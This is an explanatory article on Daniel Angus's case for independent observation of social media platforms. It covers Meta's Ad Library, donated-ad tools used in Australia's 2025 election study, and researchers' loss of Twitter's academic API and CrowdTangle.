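# Daniel Angus on independent algorithmic auditing and researcher access to platform data

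## Why Angus says platform transparency is not enough

Daniel Angus is professor of digital communication at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane and director of its Digital Media Research Centre. He works with colleagues at several universities to develop software for studying what people see on social media, especially advertising, which each user sees privately. He argues that platforms' own disclosures cannot show how their systems behave, and that outsiders need both their own ways to observe those systems and a legal right to data.

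A recommender system is the software that ranks the available material for each user of a platform, usually by predicting from past behaviour what that person will watch, click or share. The ranked result is the user's feed. Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) point out in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix* that platforms can hardly do without such software, because they carry far more content than anyone could go through unaided. In targeted advertising, the advertiser typically picks an audience, for example by age, suburb or interests, and the platform's system then decides which members of that audience get the ad. As a result, two neighbours can spend an evening on the same app without seeing a single post or ad in common.

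Researchers can study platforms in several ways. An API (application programming interface) lets their software request data from a platform in bulk, on the company's terms. Scraping means copying publicly visible pages automatically, often without the company's consent. An ad library is a platform's own searchable archive of advertisements on its service. In data donation, volunteers share what they see with researchers without going through the company, usually by using a browser plug-in or phone app. An algorithmic audit is a systematic outside test of what an automated system does, and it can use any of these sources or records that the operator must hand over. For instance, an auditor might open two accounts that differ only in the stated age and compare what each is shown.

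### Two words for looking at a platform

Angus draws his central distinction most fully in a 2026 article, *Big Tech knows what its algorithms are doing. Australia should too*. The Klaxon, an Australian news site, and 360info first published it around the end of August 2026. A companion piece in the same 360info collection, reprinted by its author in *Some Reflections on the 'Age of Anger', for 360info* (Bruns, 2026), dates from 28 August.

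Angus uses "transparency" to mean a platform's disclosure of information about itself, such as moderation statistics, an ad archive, explanations of parts of an algorithm or researcher access to selected datasets. He grants that these things have value but objects that the platform still decides what anyone can see. Observability, by contrast, is the ability of outsiders to see independently how a platform behaves in practice, including what it shows its users. It depends little on how much the company publishes. A single volunteer with a plug-in gives outsiders a small way to check the platform, which a thousand pages of company figures might not.

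The term is older than his article. In *Towards platform observability*, Rieder and Hofmann (2020) set out three principles for regulators on the scope of scrutiny, its empirical and temporal dimension, and the capacities a society needs to learn about platforms. They also questioned the popular picture of a "black box" that someone only has to open. A later paper on European law, *Outside the Black Box*, sums up their aim as "structural, real-time access to the means of platform knowledge production".

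Angus adopted the term "observability" early and has come to use it more precisely, though what he asks for has changed much less than his terminology. *Platform-Based Political Advertising* (Angus, Andrejevic and colleagues, 2022) cited Rieder and Hofmann for the term, but still faulted the companies' advertising dashboards for stopping short of "full transparency", as if more transparency would be enough. Two years later, in *Social Media Algorithms are Shrouded in Secrecy. We’re Trying to Change That*, written for The Conversation, Angus asked for more transparent access to data and did not use the word observability. By October 2025 he was warning a Senate inquiry about "blind spots in platform observability", according to ADM+S Centre's *ADM+S researcher informs Senate inquiry of ‘astroturfing’ and hidden political advertising online* (2025).

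### The argument in four steps

The 2026 article begins with social media's role in news. The Reuters Institute found that, on average across 48 countries and territories, 54 per cent of people now get online news from social media and video networks, compared with 51 per cent from news organisations' own websites and apps. Angus's argument is based on his concern that a handful of companies run the systems that sort this material.

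Angus argues that nobody outside a platform company can see everything its users are shown because, as he said in 2024, content differs for every user and soon vanishes. Carah, Weatherall and Angus (2026), in *Australia wants a ‘digital duty of care’. But how will we check*, compare this with broadcasting. Anyone could watch a broadcast, and ratings agencies independent of the station measured its audience. A platform measures its own audience, sells the advertising and reports on its own performance. As a result, outsiders struggle to establish how dubious ads circulate among millions of people over time, even though any Australian can open an app and come across one.

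Angus, Burgess and Third claim that the order and quantity of what a person sees can be harmful even when each item is acceptable. They give the example of endless makeup videos for girls. No single video breaks a rule, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would pass them all. The three also report that YouTube spreads such videos out in teenagers' feeds to limit how often they see them. Their evidence is YouTube's own blog, which is the kind of assurance that Angus elsewhere wants outsiders to be able to test.

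Advertising also raises the problem of who gets left out. Platforms offer users a "why am I seeing this ad?" button, but Carah, Weatherall and Angus object that the reason one person received an ad tells us very little about who did not receive it. If a job ad is shown only to men, they can't tell from the ad that women were excluded. To study such patterns, researchers need many people's feeds, kept in sequence. *Observing “tuned” advertising on digital platforms* (Carah, Hayden and colleagues, 2024), which Angus co-wrote, took a first step by visualising donated ads as sequences.

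Platforms hold the records of what each user saw, how the user responded and what the system recommended next, and they choose what to release. They can also withdraw access they once offered. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online* that Twitter ended free API access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, a year later. In October 2026, Meta, TikTok and X were also challenging requests from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, for detailed content moderation metrics, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures*. Angus, Andrejevic and colleagues noted in 2022 that no independent body verified the figures platforms published about political ads.

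Angus's last premise is that a regulator cannot test whether a company complies if it relies on that company's evidence. He objects to letting platforms identify the risks, decide how to measure them, judge their own remedies and supply the proof. Under that arrangement, he thinks Australia's proposed digital duty of care, a legal duty to find and reduce risks in a service's design, would become an "underwhelming compliance exercise".

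Angus argues that governments cannot tell whether regulation works by relying "primarily" on the companies' evidence. Without that qualifier, this would be the step in his argument most open to challenge. Tax offices work largely from what taxpayers declare, but they still catch people because they can compare declarations with records from banks or employers. Angus is asking for the same kind of comparison for platforms. His argument does not require that platforms lie, only that nobody has a second set of records to check against theirs.

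Angus therefore concludes that a society needs independent means of observation as well as data that platforms are compelled to provide. His list of what Australia needs includes regulatory powers to obtain platform data, data donation, measurement through browsers and phones, secure research environments, and protection for people who do public-interest research. His model for part of this is the Australian Internet Observatory, a national research facility. *Building National Research Infrastructure for Digital Platform Observability at Scale* (Mamaev, Angus and colleagues, 2026) describes how the observatory brings together data from platforms' APIs and data that users donate.

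### A report, a plug-in and a compelled dataset

Suppose a company reports that it removed two million scam posts in a quarter. This is a form of transparency. The number may be accurate, and a sudden fall in it would be worth knowing about. But readers can't tell from it how many scam posts stayed up, who saw them, or whether the company changed its definition of a scam between reports. They can't find out for themselves either, because the company chose the category, counted the posts and keeps them.

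A volunteer's browser plug-in provides a narrow kind of observability. In 2022, Angus, Andrejevic and colleagues described the plug-in that the Australian Ad Observatory uses to collect donated ads. It detects sponsored posts as the volunteer scrolls through Facebook on a personal computer and sends them anonymously to a central server, along with any demographic details the volunteer has agreed to give. The volunteer does nothing further, and Facebook has no say in which ads the server receives. That version collected ads only from Facebook in a desktop browser, and people who install research software may well differ from people who don't.

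A dataset that a company must hand over by law, and that researchers then check against donated data, is hard to classify. On a strict reading of Angus's definitions, it is still disclosure, because legislators choose the categories but the company's staff extract the records and could leave some out, deliberately or by accident. Even a small number of donated ads can reveal such omissions. If the law requires a record of every ad shown in Australia in a month, and the record omits one ad in twenty, the chance that a fair sample of 100 donated ads all appear in it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. A sample far too small to describe the country's advertising can therefore show that the record is incomplete. Smaller gaps take more donations to detect. If the record omits one ad in a hundred, a sample of 100 would miss the fault more than a third of the time. The method also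 fails if the missing ads went mainly to the sort of person who never volunteers.

The combination can therefore be called observability, but only for what a user's screen displays, such as the ad itself, the advertiser and the time. Users' screens don't show what an advertiser paid or the system's estimate of how likely a click was, so for those fields outsiders depend on the company's honesty and its fear of penalties.

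Other scholars use the term "observability" more broadly. *Outside the Black Box* treats some of the data duties in the European Union's Digital Services Act as observability policies. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, apply the term to what that law's Transparency Database makes possible, although the database consists of platforms' own stated reasons for their moderation decisions. Angus's position is somewhere in between. He includes data that platforms are compelled to provide in what he calls an "ecosystem of observability", which suggests that he sees observability as a property of the whole arrangement rather than of each dataset in it.

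That reading also explains why Angus dismisses Meta's "clean rooms", closed computing environments in which approved researchers analyse data under restrictions, yet asks for secure research environments a few paragraphs later. He presumably objects to Meta setting the conditions of entry and the structure of the data, rather than to closed environments in themselves.

### What users received, and why

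A serious objection to watching platforms from outside is that it shows what users received but not why the system chose it. If a 20-year-old man keeps getting betting ads and his aunt gets none, the betting company may have targeted young men. Or it may have targeted all adults, and the platform's system showed the ads to young men because it predicted they would click. Or other advertisers may have outbid the company to reach the aunt. The donated ads would look the same in all three cases, but different parties would be responsible.

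Angus can accept this, because he has never proposed to rely on donated data alone. In 2024 he described data donation as what researchers use when they lack direct access, and urged Australia to follow the European Union in compelling platforms to provide data. The 2026 article calls for both together. In the betting example, the advertiser's recorded choices would show whether it had targeted young men, and bidding records would show whether it had lost an auction to show the aunt its ad. The donated ads would show whether the records matched what people received.

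The objection still partly holds. In the 2024 article Angus wrote that donated ads had helped to uncover details of the targeting process itself. That is plausible for patterns, such as which groups an ad reaches, but less so for the reasons behind them. Angus, Burgess and Third say that what matters about an algorithm is which signals it maximises, whose interests it serves and what effects it has at scale. Outsiders can study the effects by themselves, but the signals are in the company's files. Even complete files may contain only a score that a machine-learning model computed from large amounts of behavioural data, without a reason that a person would recognise. Rieder and Hofmann's doubts about the idea of a box that can be opened seem justified here.

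### Evidence in a platform's favour

Angus thinks that platforms should welcome independent scrutiny because it can separate systemic problems from anecdotes, test whether a company's remedies work, and make regulation based on assumptions or political pressure less likely. A screenshot of a vile recommendation can spread widely whether one user saw it or a million did, and a platform that defends itself with its own statistics convinces few people. Independent data might be more convincing. This is a reasonable expectation, but the article names no platform that independent evidence has cleared.

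Angus argued in 2024 that rules made without knowledge of what happens online are either too broad, so that they restrict legitimate expression, or too narrow to reach the causes of harm. Angus, Burgess and Third found a new example in September 2026, when the Australian government promoted the idea that users could switch "the algorithm" off. They replied that a chronological feed still runs on rules about what to include and in what order.

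Researchers at Angus's centre disagree about how much blame platforms deserve. Bruns, a professor there, calls it lazy and wrong to explain public anger by technology, and points instead to housing costs, the pandemic and the climate. Angus describes algorithmic systems as "force multipliers" for those who exploit division. Both could be partly right, but working out how much each explanation contributes would require records of who saw what, which only the companies currently have.

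## What ad libraries leave out and what donated ads show

Meta's Ad Library, which Angus has criticised since at least 2020, lets anyone look up an ordinary Australian ad on Facebook or Instagram, such as one for running shoes, while its campaign lasts. The entry disappears when the campaign ends, as Carah and colleagues found when they audited the main platforms' archives. Ads about elections, politics or social issues stay for seven years, and Meta adds who funded them, how much the advertiser spent and how many people they reached. Meta gives the spending as a range and includes a breakdown of who saw the ad, according to its *Offering Greater Transparency for Social Issue, Electoral or Political Ads* (2019).

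Facebook requires Australian advertisers who want to run political ads to prove their identity with government-issued photo ID and put a "Paid for by" label on the ad. The requirement at first covered only electoral and political ads, and Facebook extended it to social issue ads in June 2021, according to Mumbrella's *Facebook expands transparency for social issue ads in Australia*.

Meta says its library includes every political and social issue ad on the two services. A Meta press release carried by Publicnow promises to add ads that run without the label, but the library can only include ads that advertisers declare or Meta catches. Meta also offers approved users a separate dataset of the targeting choices behind political ads since August 2020.

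The seven-year retention period has begun to expire for the oldest ads. In 2025 Meta updated its launch announcement, Leathern's *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* (2018), to say that the first ads would leave the library on 24 May. On that schedule, the ads from Australia's 2022 election will be removed in 2029. Who Targets Me, a group that monitors online political advertising, lamented the loss in *The disappearing ad library* and called the archive "an extremely valuable resource".

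### What is missing from the library

Angus had been more critical of the library in November 2020, when he presented a joint submission with QUT colleagues and told a Victorian parliamentary committee that it was "far too limited to be useful". He complained especially that it missed campaigns by third parties, meaning groups other than parties and candidates (Parliament of Victoria, *Inquiry into the Impact of Social Media on Elections and Electoral Administration*, transcript, 2020). Seven months later, Facebook extended its rules to social issues, which partly addressed that complaint.

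In *‘Dark ads’ challenge truth and our democracy*, Angus and Andrejevic (2025) make the broader criticism that platforms' ad tools tell outsiders little about the algorithms that deliver ads or the audiences that advertisers target. They slightly overstate the case on targeting, because Meta has a separate dataset that covers targeting for political ads, although nobody can use it without Meta's approval. They seem to be right about delivery, because the library doesn't explain how the system chose among the people the advertiser was willing to reach.

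They also object that the tools show little about the combination of ads one person sees. In the 2024 American presidential campaign, a political action committee linked to Elon Musk told Arab-American voters that Kamala Harris was a firm ally of Israel while telling Jewish voters that she supported Palestine. An archive that holds both ads lets a journalist compare them, which no recipient could easily do, but it can't show whether anyone received both or what else was in recipients' feeds.

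The location data are coarse too. In a 2022 conference paper, Angus and colleagues including Bruns and Andrejevic pointed out that advertisers could target a single suburb or postcode, while Meta's dashboards reported location only by state. If a candidate promised one Brisbane suburb a new road and promised the next suburb to stop it, the library would list both ads only as shown in Queensland.

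Meta's other tool, the "Why am I seeing this ad?" button, dates from 2014. Angus, Burgess and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Facebook's "Why Am I Seeing This Ad" Feature*, observed that Meta publishes the content of ads in aggregate but explains their targeting only privately, to each user. So they pooled the explanations that volunteers had received and found 324,868 distinct interest labels, some as specific as a single television programme. Most ads, however, came with explanations based on age, gender or location. A 34-year-old woman who clicks the button may learn only that the advertiser wanted to reach women of about her age in her city.

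The library has no information on spending, reach or targeting for non-political ads in Australia. This matters for research on alcohol, gambling and scam ads, which nobody may look for until they have gone. *Summary of Infant and Toddler Formula Ads* (Parker, Luong and colleagues, 2025), which Angus co-wrote, reported that more than a quarter of participants aged 16 to 44 received formula ads during that year's collection. That figure could not have come from the library, which doesn't record who saw such ads.

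In a submission to a Senate inquiry, Angus and fifteen co-authors also complained that lobby groups can choose their own category labels, such as "non-profit" or "environmental conservation" (Angus, Andrejevic and colleagues, 2025, *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Information Integrity*). ADM+S is the Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. In its final report, as quoted by The Point (2026), the team goes further and claims that posing as a grassroots group lowers the reporting requirements and lets advertisers "skirt Meta's policies".

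That may happen, but the submission's examples don't show it. The submission gives spending figures for every group it singles out, and the library publishes spending only for political and social issue ads. Meta must therefore have put at least some of these groups' ads in the stricter tier, whatever the groups called themselves. The misleading label deceives readers but doesn't necessarily hide the ad. Groups whose ads were all left out of that tier would have no spending figures, so nobody can count them from the library.

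Carah and colleagues, including Angus, doubt that even a complete library would be enough. They argue that it would be too big for people to make sense of and would keep researchers hunting for bad ads when they should be studying how the system adjusts the flow of ads to each person. This is a good argument for collecting sequences of ads but a weak one against better archives, because a health group that wants to complain about a particular beer ad still needs a copy of it.

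### Four benchmarks

*Computational Methods for Improving the Observability of Platform-Based Advertising* (2024), by Angus, Hayden and nine others, proposes a way to compare the available tools. ADM+S's *Advance Australia uses old news to spread malinformation through advertising campaigns* lists the four benchmarks: systematic observation of the ads published, details of the advertiser, demographics of the people associated with each ad, and patterns of ads as they unfold within feeds. The table applies them to the Ad Library, the Australian Ad Observatory's browser plug-in, and the Observatory's phone app, which is called the Mobile Online Advertising Toolkit (MOAT).

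| Benchmark | Meta Ad Library | Browser plug-in | MOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic observation | Good for political ads; other ads only while they run | Only ads that volunteers meet on Facebook in a desktop browser | Only ads that participants meet in the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok apps |
| Advertiser details | Funder, spending and reach for political ads; little for others | Advertiser's page, ad text and Meta's explanation to the user; no spending | Whatever the screen shows, such as a name or "Paid for by" label; no spending |
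| Demographics | Group totals, for political ads only | Volunteers' own answers, for any ad | Participants' own answers, for any ad |
| Patterns within feeds | None | Each volunteer's ads in order, with times | Each participant's ads across three apps, without the posts between them |

For political ads, the library is clearly the best of the three on the first two benchmarks, because a few thousand volunteers will never see every ad in a national campaign, and the ads they see don't show what the advertiser paid. Donated ads are better on the last two benchmarks, and for most commercial advertising they are better on three of the four. Angus says that "no single method alone" overcomes the limits of what platforms provide.

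The fourth benchmark is the least familiar. Carah and colleagues plotted one volunteer's alcohol ads by the hour and found that they increased later in the day, with peaks at 6pm and after 8pm. They then compared two other sequences, one from a person who received alcohol ads at a steady rate and one from a person who received two intense bursts. The two people could look alike in a simple count, but a burst might matter a great deal to someone trying to stop drinking.

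### From a browser extension to a phone app

The Australian work on donated ads began at Monash University, with Angus as a collaborator. *Unregulated and Segmented Dark Ads on Social Media* (Andrejevic, Fordyce and colleagues, 2020) examined dark ads, which only their recipients see and which soon vanish. In the 2019 federal election, for example, the Liberal Party falsely accused Labor of planning to raise taxes on popular cars and aimed the ads at Facebook users interested in particular types of vehicle. The team built a browser extension that let volunteers donate the Facebook ads they saw, and researchers could filter the results by the volunteers' sex, income or party preference. The team described the tool as the first attempt to make public how advertising is distributed across demographic groups.

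The Australian Ad Observatory launched in October 2021 with a similar plug-in. By 2024 it had collected nearly 800,000 Facebook ads from over 2,100 people. That total must count sightings rather than distinct ads, because Carah and colleagues, writing the same year, reported 737,418 sightings of 328,107 distinct ads.

The project's first major use came before the 2022 federal election. Logo-recognition software found an ad that displayed the logos of Labor, the Greens and the Liberal National Party but did not properly disclose who was behind it. Journalists at the ABC, the public broadcaster, traced the website in the ad to a candidate for One Nation, a right-wing populist party. One Nation then disendorsed the candidate, and the Australian Electoral Commission investigated, according to *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (Angus, Obeid and colleagues, 2024). A single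 donated ad was enough to start this, whether or not the volunteer who saw it was typical.

Estimates of how common something is depend heavily on a typical sample, and the same report describes the problems with this one. Many volunteers had heard of the project through the ABC, and the sample leaned towards educated and progressive people. Men over 55 supplied too many of the ads and women under 45 too few. One participant donated 25,788 ads, while most donated no more than a thousand.

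Facebook also disguises its ads in the page's code to defeat ad blockers, which makes them harder for the plug-in to find. About a third of those who signed up could not donate any ads, apparently because Facebook served them a different version of the page. Changes to the site also left gaps in the collection in September and October 2022. A platform can therefore interrupt this kind of observation by accident, or do it deliberately and claim it was an accident.

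MOAT works from the picture on the screen, so it should be less vulnerable to changes in a page's code. ADM+S's *The Mobile Observation Ad Toolkit*, a privacy policy for an earlier alcohol study, describes how the Android version works. The app records the screen while the participant has Facebook, Instagram or TikTok open, and uses image analysis to pick out the ads. It discards recordings of other apps. Participants can delete any image before sending it, which protects their privacy but also lets them remove ads they find embarrassing.

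### The 2025 election study

Before the federal election of 3 May 2025, the team recruited 106 people in key electorates to run MOAT on their phones. They collected 22,370 ads, an average of 211 each, and classed 580 (2.6 per cent) as political, or between five and six per person. Political ads made up about 5 per cent of the ads collected on Facebook, 2 per cent on Instagram and almost none on TikTok, according to notes on a talk by Angus in Bruns (2025), *Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising*. These figures cover only paid ads because MOAT is designed not to collect ordinary posts, and Angus says that most political content online is unpaid.

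Angus and colleagues give the collection period as two weeks in the summary of their Senate submission but four weeks in the main text. When QUT (2026) announced the final report, it described the period only as "the weeks leading up to election day". The daily rate depends on which figure is right, since 211 ads per person is about 15 a day over two weeks but fewer than eight a day over four.

The reported shares of third-party ads are harder to reconcile. Five days before the vote, *What political ads are Australians seeing online* (Angus, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reported roughly one third-party ad for every party ad. The September submission attributes about 7 per cent of the 580 political ads, or some 41, to third parties. QUT's March 2026 announcement says third-party groups "dominated" political advertising.

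The first two figures could both be right only if nearly 500 of the political ads arrived after the interim count and hardly any of those came from third parties. According to Bruns's notes, most of the political ads did appear in the final days, but it seems likelier that the team changed its definition of a third party or that the interim claim drew partly on other data. "Dominated" may refer to money, since Bruns also records that advocacy groups together spent more on Facebook than either major party. The safest figure for what the participants saw is 7 per cent, because it is the only one tied to a stated total.

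The team's main concern was astroturfing, in which an organisation hides who is behind a message so that it seems to come from ordinary citizens. One example that reached participants was Australians for Natural Gas, whose ads showed tradespeople, families and cooks with the slogan "It's time to turn on the gas". The ABC obtained emails showing that Freshwater Strategy, the pollster for the conservative Coalition, was helping to run what looked like a community campaign. According to the submission, the group bought Meta ads without registering as a significant third party with the electoral commission. The submission gives two ranges for the group's spending on these ads, $33,000 to $49,000 and $37,000 to $54,000.

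Donated ads showed that the campaign reached people's phones, the ad library recorded its spending, and leaked emails revealed its connection to the Coalition's pollster. Neither the donated ads nor the library would have exposed that connection alone. An ad's authorisation line can satisfy electoral rules with a name and address that most voters wouldn't recognise.

### What 106 phones can support

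A sample like this can show that a campaign existed and reached somebody, but it is poor evidence that something did not happen. If none of 106 randomly chosen voters sees an ad, the share of all voters who saw it could still be as high as 2.8 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or about half a million people in an electorate of about 18 million. The actual participants weren't randomly chosen. The team paid them and picked contested seats, where parties presumably advertise more heavily, so the 2.6 per cent may be too high for the country as a whole.

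The 7 per cent figure is even less reliable, because ads from one campaign tend to reach the same phone repeatedly, and a handful of participants could have supplied most of the 41 third-party ads. Angus, Parker and colleagues fairly describe their tools as "valuable glimpses" that remain incomplete. The submission's claim that astroturfing is now "systemic" needs other evidence.

Much of that evidence comes from Meta. The submission reports that Advance Australia, a conservative lobby group, ran 4,443 ads between 1 January and 3 May 2025, spent $1.0 million to $1.6 million and received about 193 million impressions (times an ad appeared on a screen). A panel of 106 people could not have produced these figures, which come from PoliDashboard. This tool, built by the Social Media Lab at Toronto Metropolitan University, collects data from the Meta Ad Library's API every day and makes them easier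 to search and compare. Angus, Gruzd and Mai (2026) present PoliDashboard, the plug-in and MOAT as one suite in *Computational Infrastructures for the Collection and Study of Digital Platform-Based Political Advertising*.

Labor spent about $9.1 million for 653 million impressions, so Advance had at most 18 per cent of Labor's spending and 30 per cent of its impressions. Those figures don't quite support the submission's claim that this activity put Advance "in the same league as the major parties", but they are still high for a group with no candidates. Without the library, nobody outside Meta could have made the comparison.

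The library also corrects impressions that a few striking cases might leave. The submission concentrates on groups promoting gas and nuclear power, but Comms Declare's *The Astroturfing Election Report* (2025) found that pro-climate groups spent $2.4 million on Meta and Google ads over six weeks, while their opponents spent $640,000. Comms Declare campaigns on climate, so it had little reason to exaggerate its own side's advantage. The figures show that gas and nuclear campaigners weren't the only ones advertising to voters. They don't refute the finding about astroturfing, because spending openly is different from disguising who pays.

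Angus's 2020 judgment that the library was too limited to be useful therefore no longer matches his own team's practice. The complaint that nobody independently verifies Meta's figures holds up better. The team could check part of the record by looking up the Facebook and Instagram ads among the 580 and counting how many the library had listed as political, but the Senate submission reports no such test.

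## The closing of Twitter's academic API and CrowdTangle

Ad libraries and donated ads cover only paid content. Researchers who studied ordinary public posts in bulk relied for years on Twitter's API and on CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for Facebook and Instagram. The companies under study owned both tools and withdrew them within eighteen months of each other.

### What Twitter's API made possible

In 2021 Twitter added a free tier of its API for approved academics. A researcher wrote a query, such as one for every tweet from the last week of June 2020 that contained both "China" and "Australia", and used software to send it to Twitter. Twitter's servers returned the matching tweets, with details such as the author and time, in a form a program could sort and count. Ordinary developers could search only the previous seven days. Approved academics could search back to March 2006, according to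 an old tutorial still on the website of X, as Twitter is now called. They could collect about 10 million tweets a month, as Dang reported for Reuters in 2023.

*This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), a test of the academic API, pointed out that Twitter removed an account's tweets from the archive when the user closed the account or Twitter banned it. This gap mattered to anyone looking for bots, and researchers could avoid it only by collecting tweets soon after people posted them.

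Angus and three co-authors used data of that kind for *Tweet dreams* (Whelan-Shamy, Graham and colleagues, 2022), a report published by the Australia Institute, a think tank. It examined whether the Chinese government had run a campaign to sway Australian debate on Twitter during two disputes in 2020. The first followed Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. The second began when Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, tweeted an image of an Australian soldier cutting an Afghan boy's throat. The team collected 54,441 tweets from three weeks of the first dispute and 14,927 replies to Zhao's tweet.

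Earlier studies had linked Chinese operations to accounts that reply constantly, so the team began with the 100 busiest repliers in the first collection. Together, these accounts sent only 947 replies, and just five sent more than 20. The team then looked for accounts that repeatedly retweeted the same tweets within 60 seconds of each other. Seven of the ten largest clusters consisted of critics of Beijing, mostly supporters of the Hong Kong protests, and another consisted of fans of the Korean pop group BTS.

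The replies to Zhao looked more suspicious. In the largest cluster of near-simultaneous replies, pro-China accounts repeatedly pasted the same abuse of Australia. One of the main accounts had two followers and another had none. Thirty pro-China accounts appeared in both collections. Some seemed automated, and many went quiet soon after Zhao's tweet, but they tweeted mostly about other things than Australia. The team concluded that it had no evidence of a "major" government-backed campaign.

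This weakens the suspicion but does not disprove it. The team missed about a fifth of the replies to Zhao and would not have detected a campaign on other topics. The Australia Institute's *Research Finds No Evidence of China Interference Campaign on #AusPol Twitter* went further than the report, stating that there was no evidence of the Chinese Communist Party using bots to shape the conversation. Still, a large campaign would probably have left traces during these two disputes. Angus says companies should welcome independent evidence in their favour, and this result is the closest his own work comes to providing it.

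Researchers could not have answered the question with the data Twitter selected. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had reported covert Chinese operations, relying largely on accounts that Twitter had already suspended and then supplied to researchers. Such data can be used to show that an operation existed, but not to measure how much of the ordinary conversation it accounted for. Collecting data early also helped, because by January 2021 Twitter had suspended 16 of the 100 busiest repliers and three more had disappeared. Anyone who first searched the archive then would have missed all 19.

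*Tweet dreams* could have relied only partly on the academic tier, because the team gathered the first collection in mid-2020, before that tier existed. The study is better evidence for the value of open access in general. Even with that access, Twitter's limits on the rate of requests caused the software errors behind the missing replies.

### The end of free access

In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company told researchers it would end free academic access. The new paid tiers ranged from US$100 to US$42,000 a month, and the cheapest bought just 10,000 tweets, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023). A former employee told Reuters that the company urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs. That explanation is plausible, although the company also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate that July, after the group published critical reports about it.

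Later in 2023, Angus and eleven other QUT researchers complained about the loss to the Australian government in a response to a draft law on misinformation. In *DMRC Submission in response to the exposure draft*, Bruns, Matamoros-Fernandez and colleagues wrote that it had "significantly hampered" their ability to track misinformation on Twitter. Researchers at their centre had done such tracking during the 2019–20 bushfires, using Twitter data to show how activists and fake accounts pushed the misleading hashtag #ArsonEmergency into the site's trending topics.

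The twelve also described platforms' existing data access as often "piecemeal, voluntary, and prone to significant change without notice", and warned of serious errors in the data companies supplied. They cited a large dataset that Facebook had given academics through a partnership called Social Science One. In 2021, half of it turned out to be missing because of production errors, as Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) recount in *Post-Post-API Age*. Even if Facebook acted in good faith, the error was a problem for researchers who had already drawn conclusions from the data.

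The best-known evidence of damage to Twitter research is a September 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. Its 167 respondents reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, while 47 continued. Bruns (2024), in *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API*, summarises a talk on what appears to be the same survey, but reports 168 research groups and about 60 per cent of projects disrupted. The coalition recruited respondents by emailing its own members and academic mailing lists, and people who had lost a project had more reason to answer. The survey therefore establishes that the change disrupted about a hundred projects, but not what share of Twitter research they represented. Most respondents also worried about legal action, which cheaper data would not prevent.

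*RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number published each year grew by a median of 25 per cent until 2023, then fell by 13 per cent. Some researchers may have lost interest in the platform after Musk bought it. But many papers published in 2024 probably used data collected before the academic API closed, so the full effect of the closure would appear later.

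*Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023), a study close to Angus's own subject, relied on an API field that identified ads. Its researchers lost both the field and their free access while they were still collecting data. Bruns saw a small benefit in the wider disruption, because Twitter had received more attention than its share of ordinary users justified and some researchers now turned to other platforms.

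### What the same data would cost in 2026

X changed its prices again in April 2026, replacing monthly plans of US$200 and US$5,000 with payment by use, as Duong (2026) records in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. It now charges half a US cent for each post and one cent for each user or follower record. X's pricing page lists a limit of 3 million posts a month for these customers, but another page of its documentation lists 2 million. Customers who need more must negotiate a contract. Paying customers can now search the full archive, which Twitter once reserved for academics.

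At those prices, the 69,368 tweets in the two *Tweet dreams* collections would cost about US$350. The team also collected 77,455 tweets from the histories of the thirty suspicious accounts, which would add about US$390, a total that a university can afford. But the team also collected the accounts' follower lists. The accounts averaged 28,228 followers, presumably because Zhao's own account was among them. Complete lists would cost about US$8,500, more than ten times as much as all the tweets.

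Continuous monitoring is harder to afford. Three million posts a month would cost US$15,000, and that is less than a third of the number academics once received free. The complaint that X has priced researchers out is therefore weaker than it was in 2023 for a single small study, but still strong for anyone who wants to map networks or monitor the platform all year. Researchers studying risks to the European Union have a separate legal route to data, which X agreed to fix in July 2026 after a fine, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026).

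### CrowdTangle and its replacement

Meta bought CrowdTangle in 2016 and let both journalists and academics use it. A reporter could search public posts on Facebook and Instagram, rank the results by engagement (likes, comments and shares), follow a link to each post and download the data, all without programming. Michael Workman of ABC News in Australia recalls on the campaign website RIP CrowdTangle that his newsroom used the tool to expose a disinformation operation run from Africa about race riots in Britain.

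CrowdTangle also had serious limits. Mimizuka and colleagues note that it covered only pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers, and that Facebook could refuse access to researchers whose work it disliked. It also did not show anyone's feed. By Angus's definitions, it was a form of transparency, and its closure took away outsiders' view of public posts, not of the recommender system.

Meta announced in March 2024 that it would close CrowdTangle. More than 180 organisations and researchers signed a letter from Mozilla asking Meta to keep it running through 2025, but Meta shut it down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election.

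Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called CrowdTangle a "degrading and deficient tool" and asked researchers to give its replacement, the Meta Content Library, a real chance. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he hoped people would see the library as "a very good-faith effort". Meta described it as more comprehensive than CrowdTangle. A UTS (2024) article called the library inferior but acknowledged that it included comments and short videos, which CrowdTangle did not.

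Clegg was less convincing about CrowdTangle's purpose, describing it as a community organising tool that had turned into a service for publishers. Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, replied in Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* that Facebook employees had trained her team on it and were enthusiastic about academics using it.

### Getting into the Content Library

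Applicants must belong to an academic institution or a non-profit organisation with research as a primary purpose. Axios' *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024) reported that Meta would exclude news publishers and anyone with commercial interests. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) called the library "virtually useless to journalists" under these rules. This is the best-supported part of the complaint because it follows from Meta's own conditions. An ABC reporter who wants to repeat the riots investigation has to find an academic partner with access.

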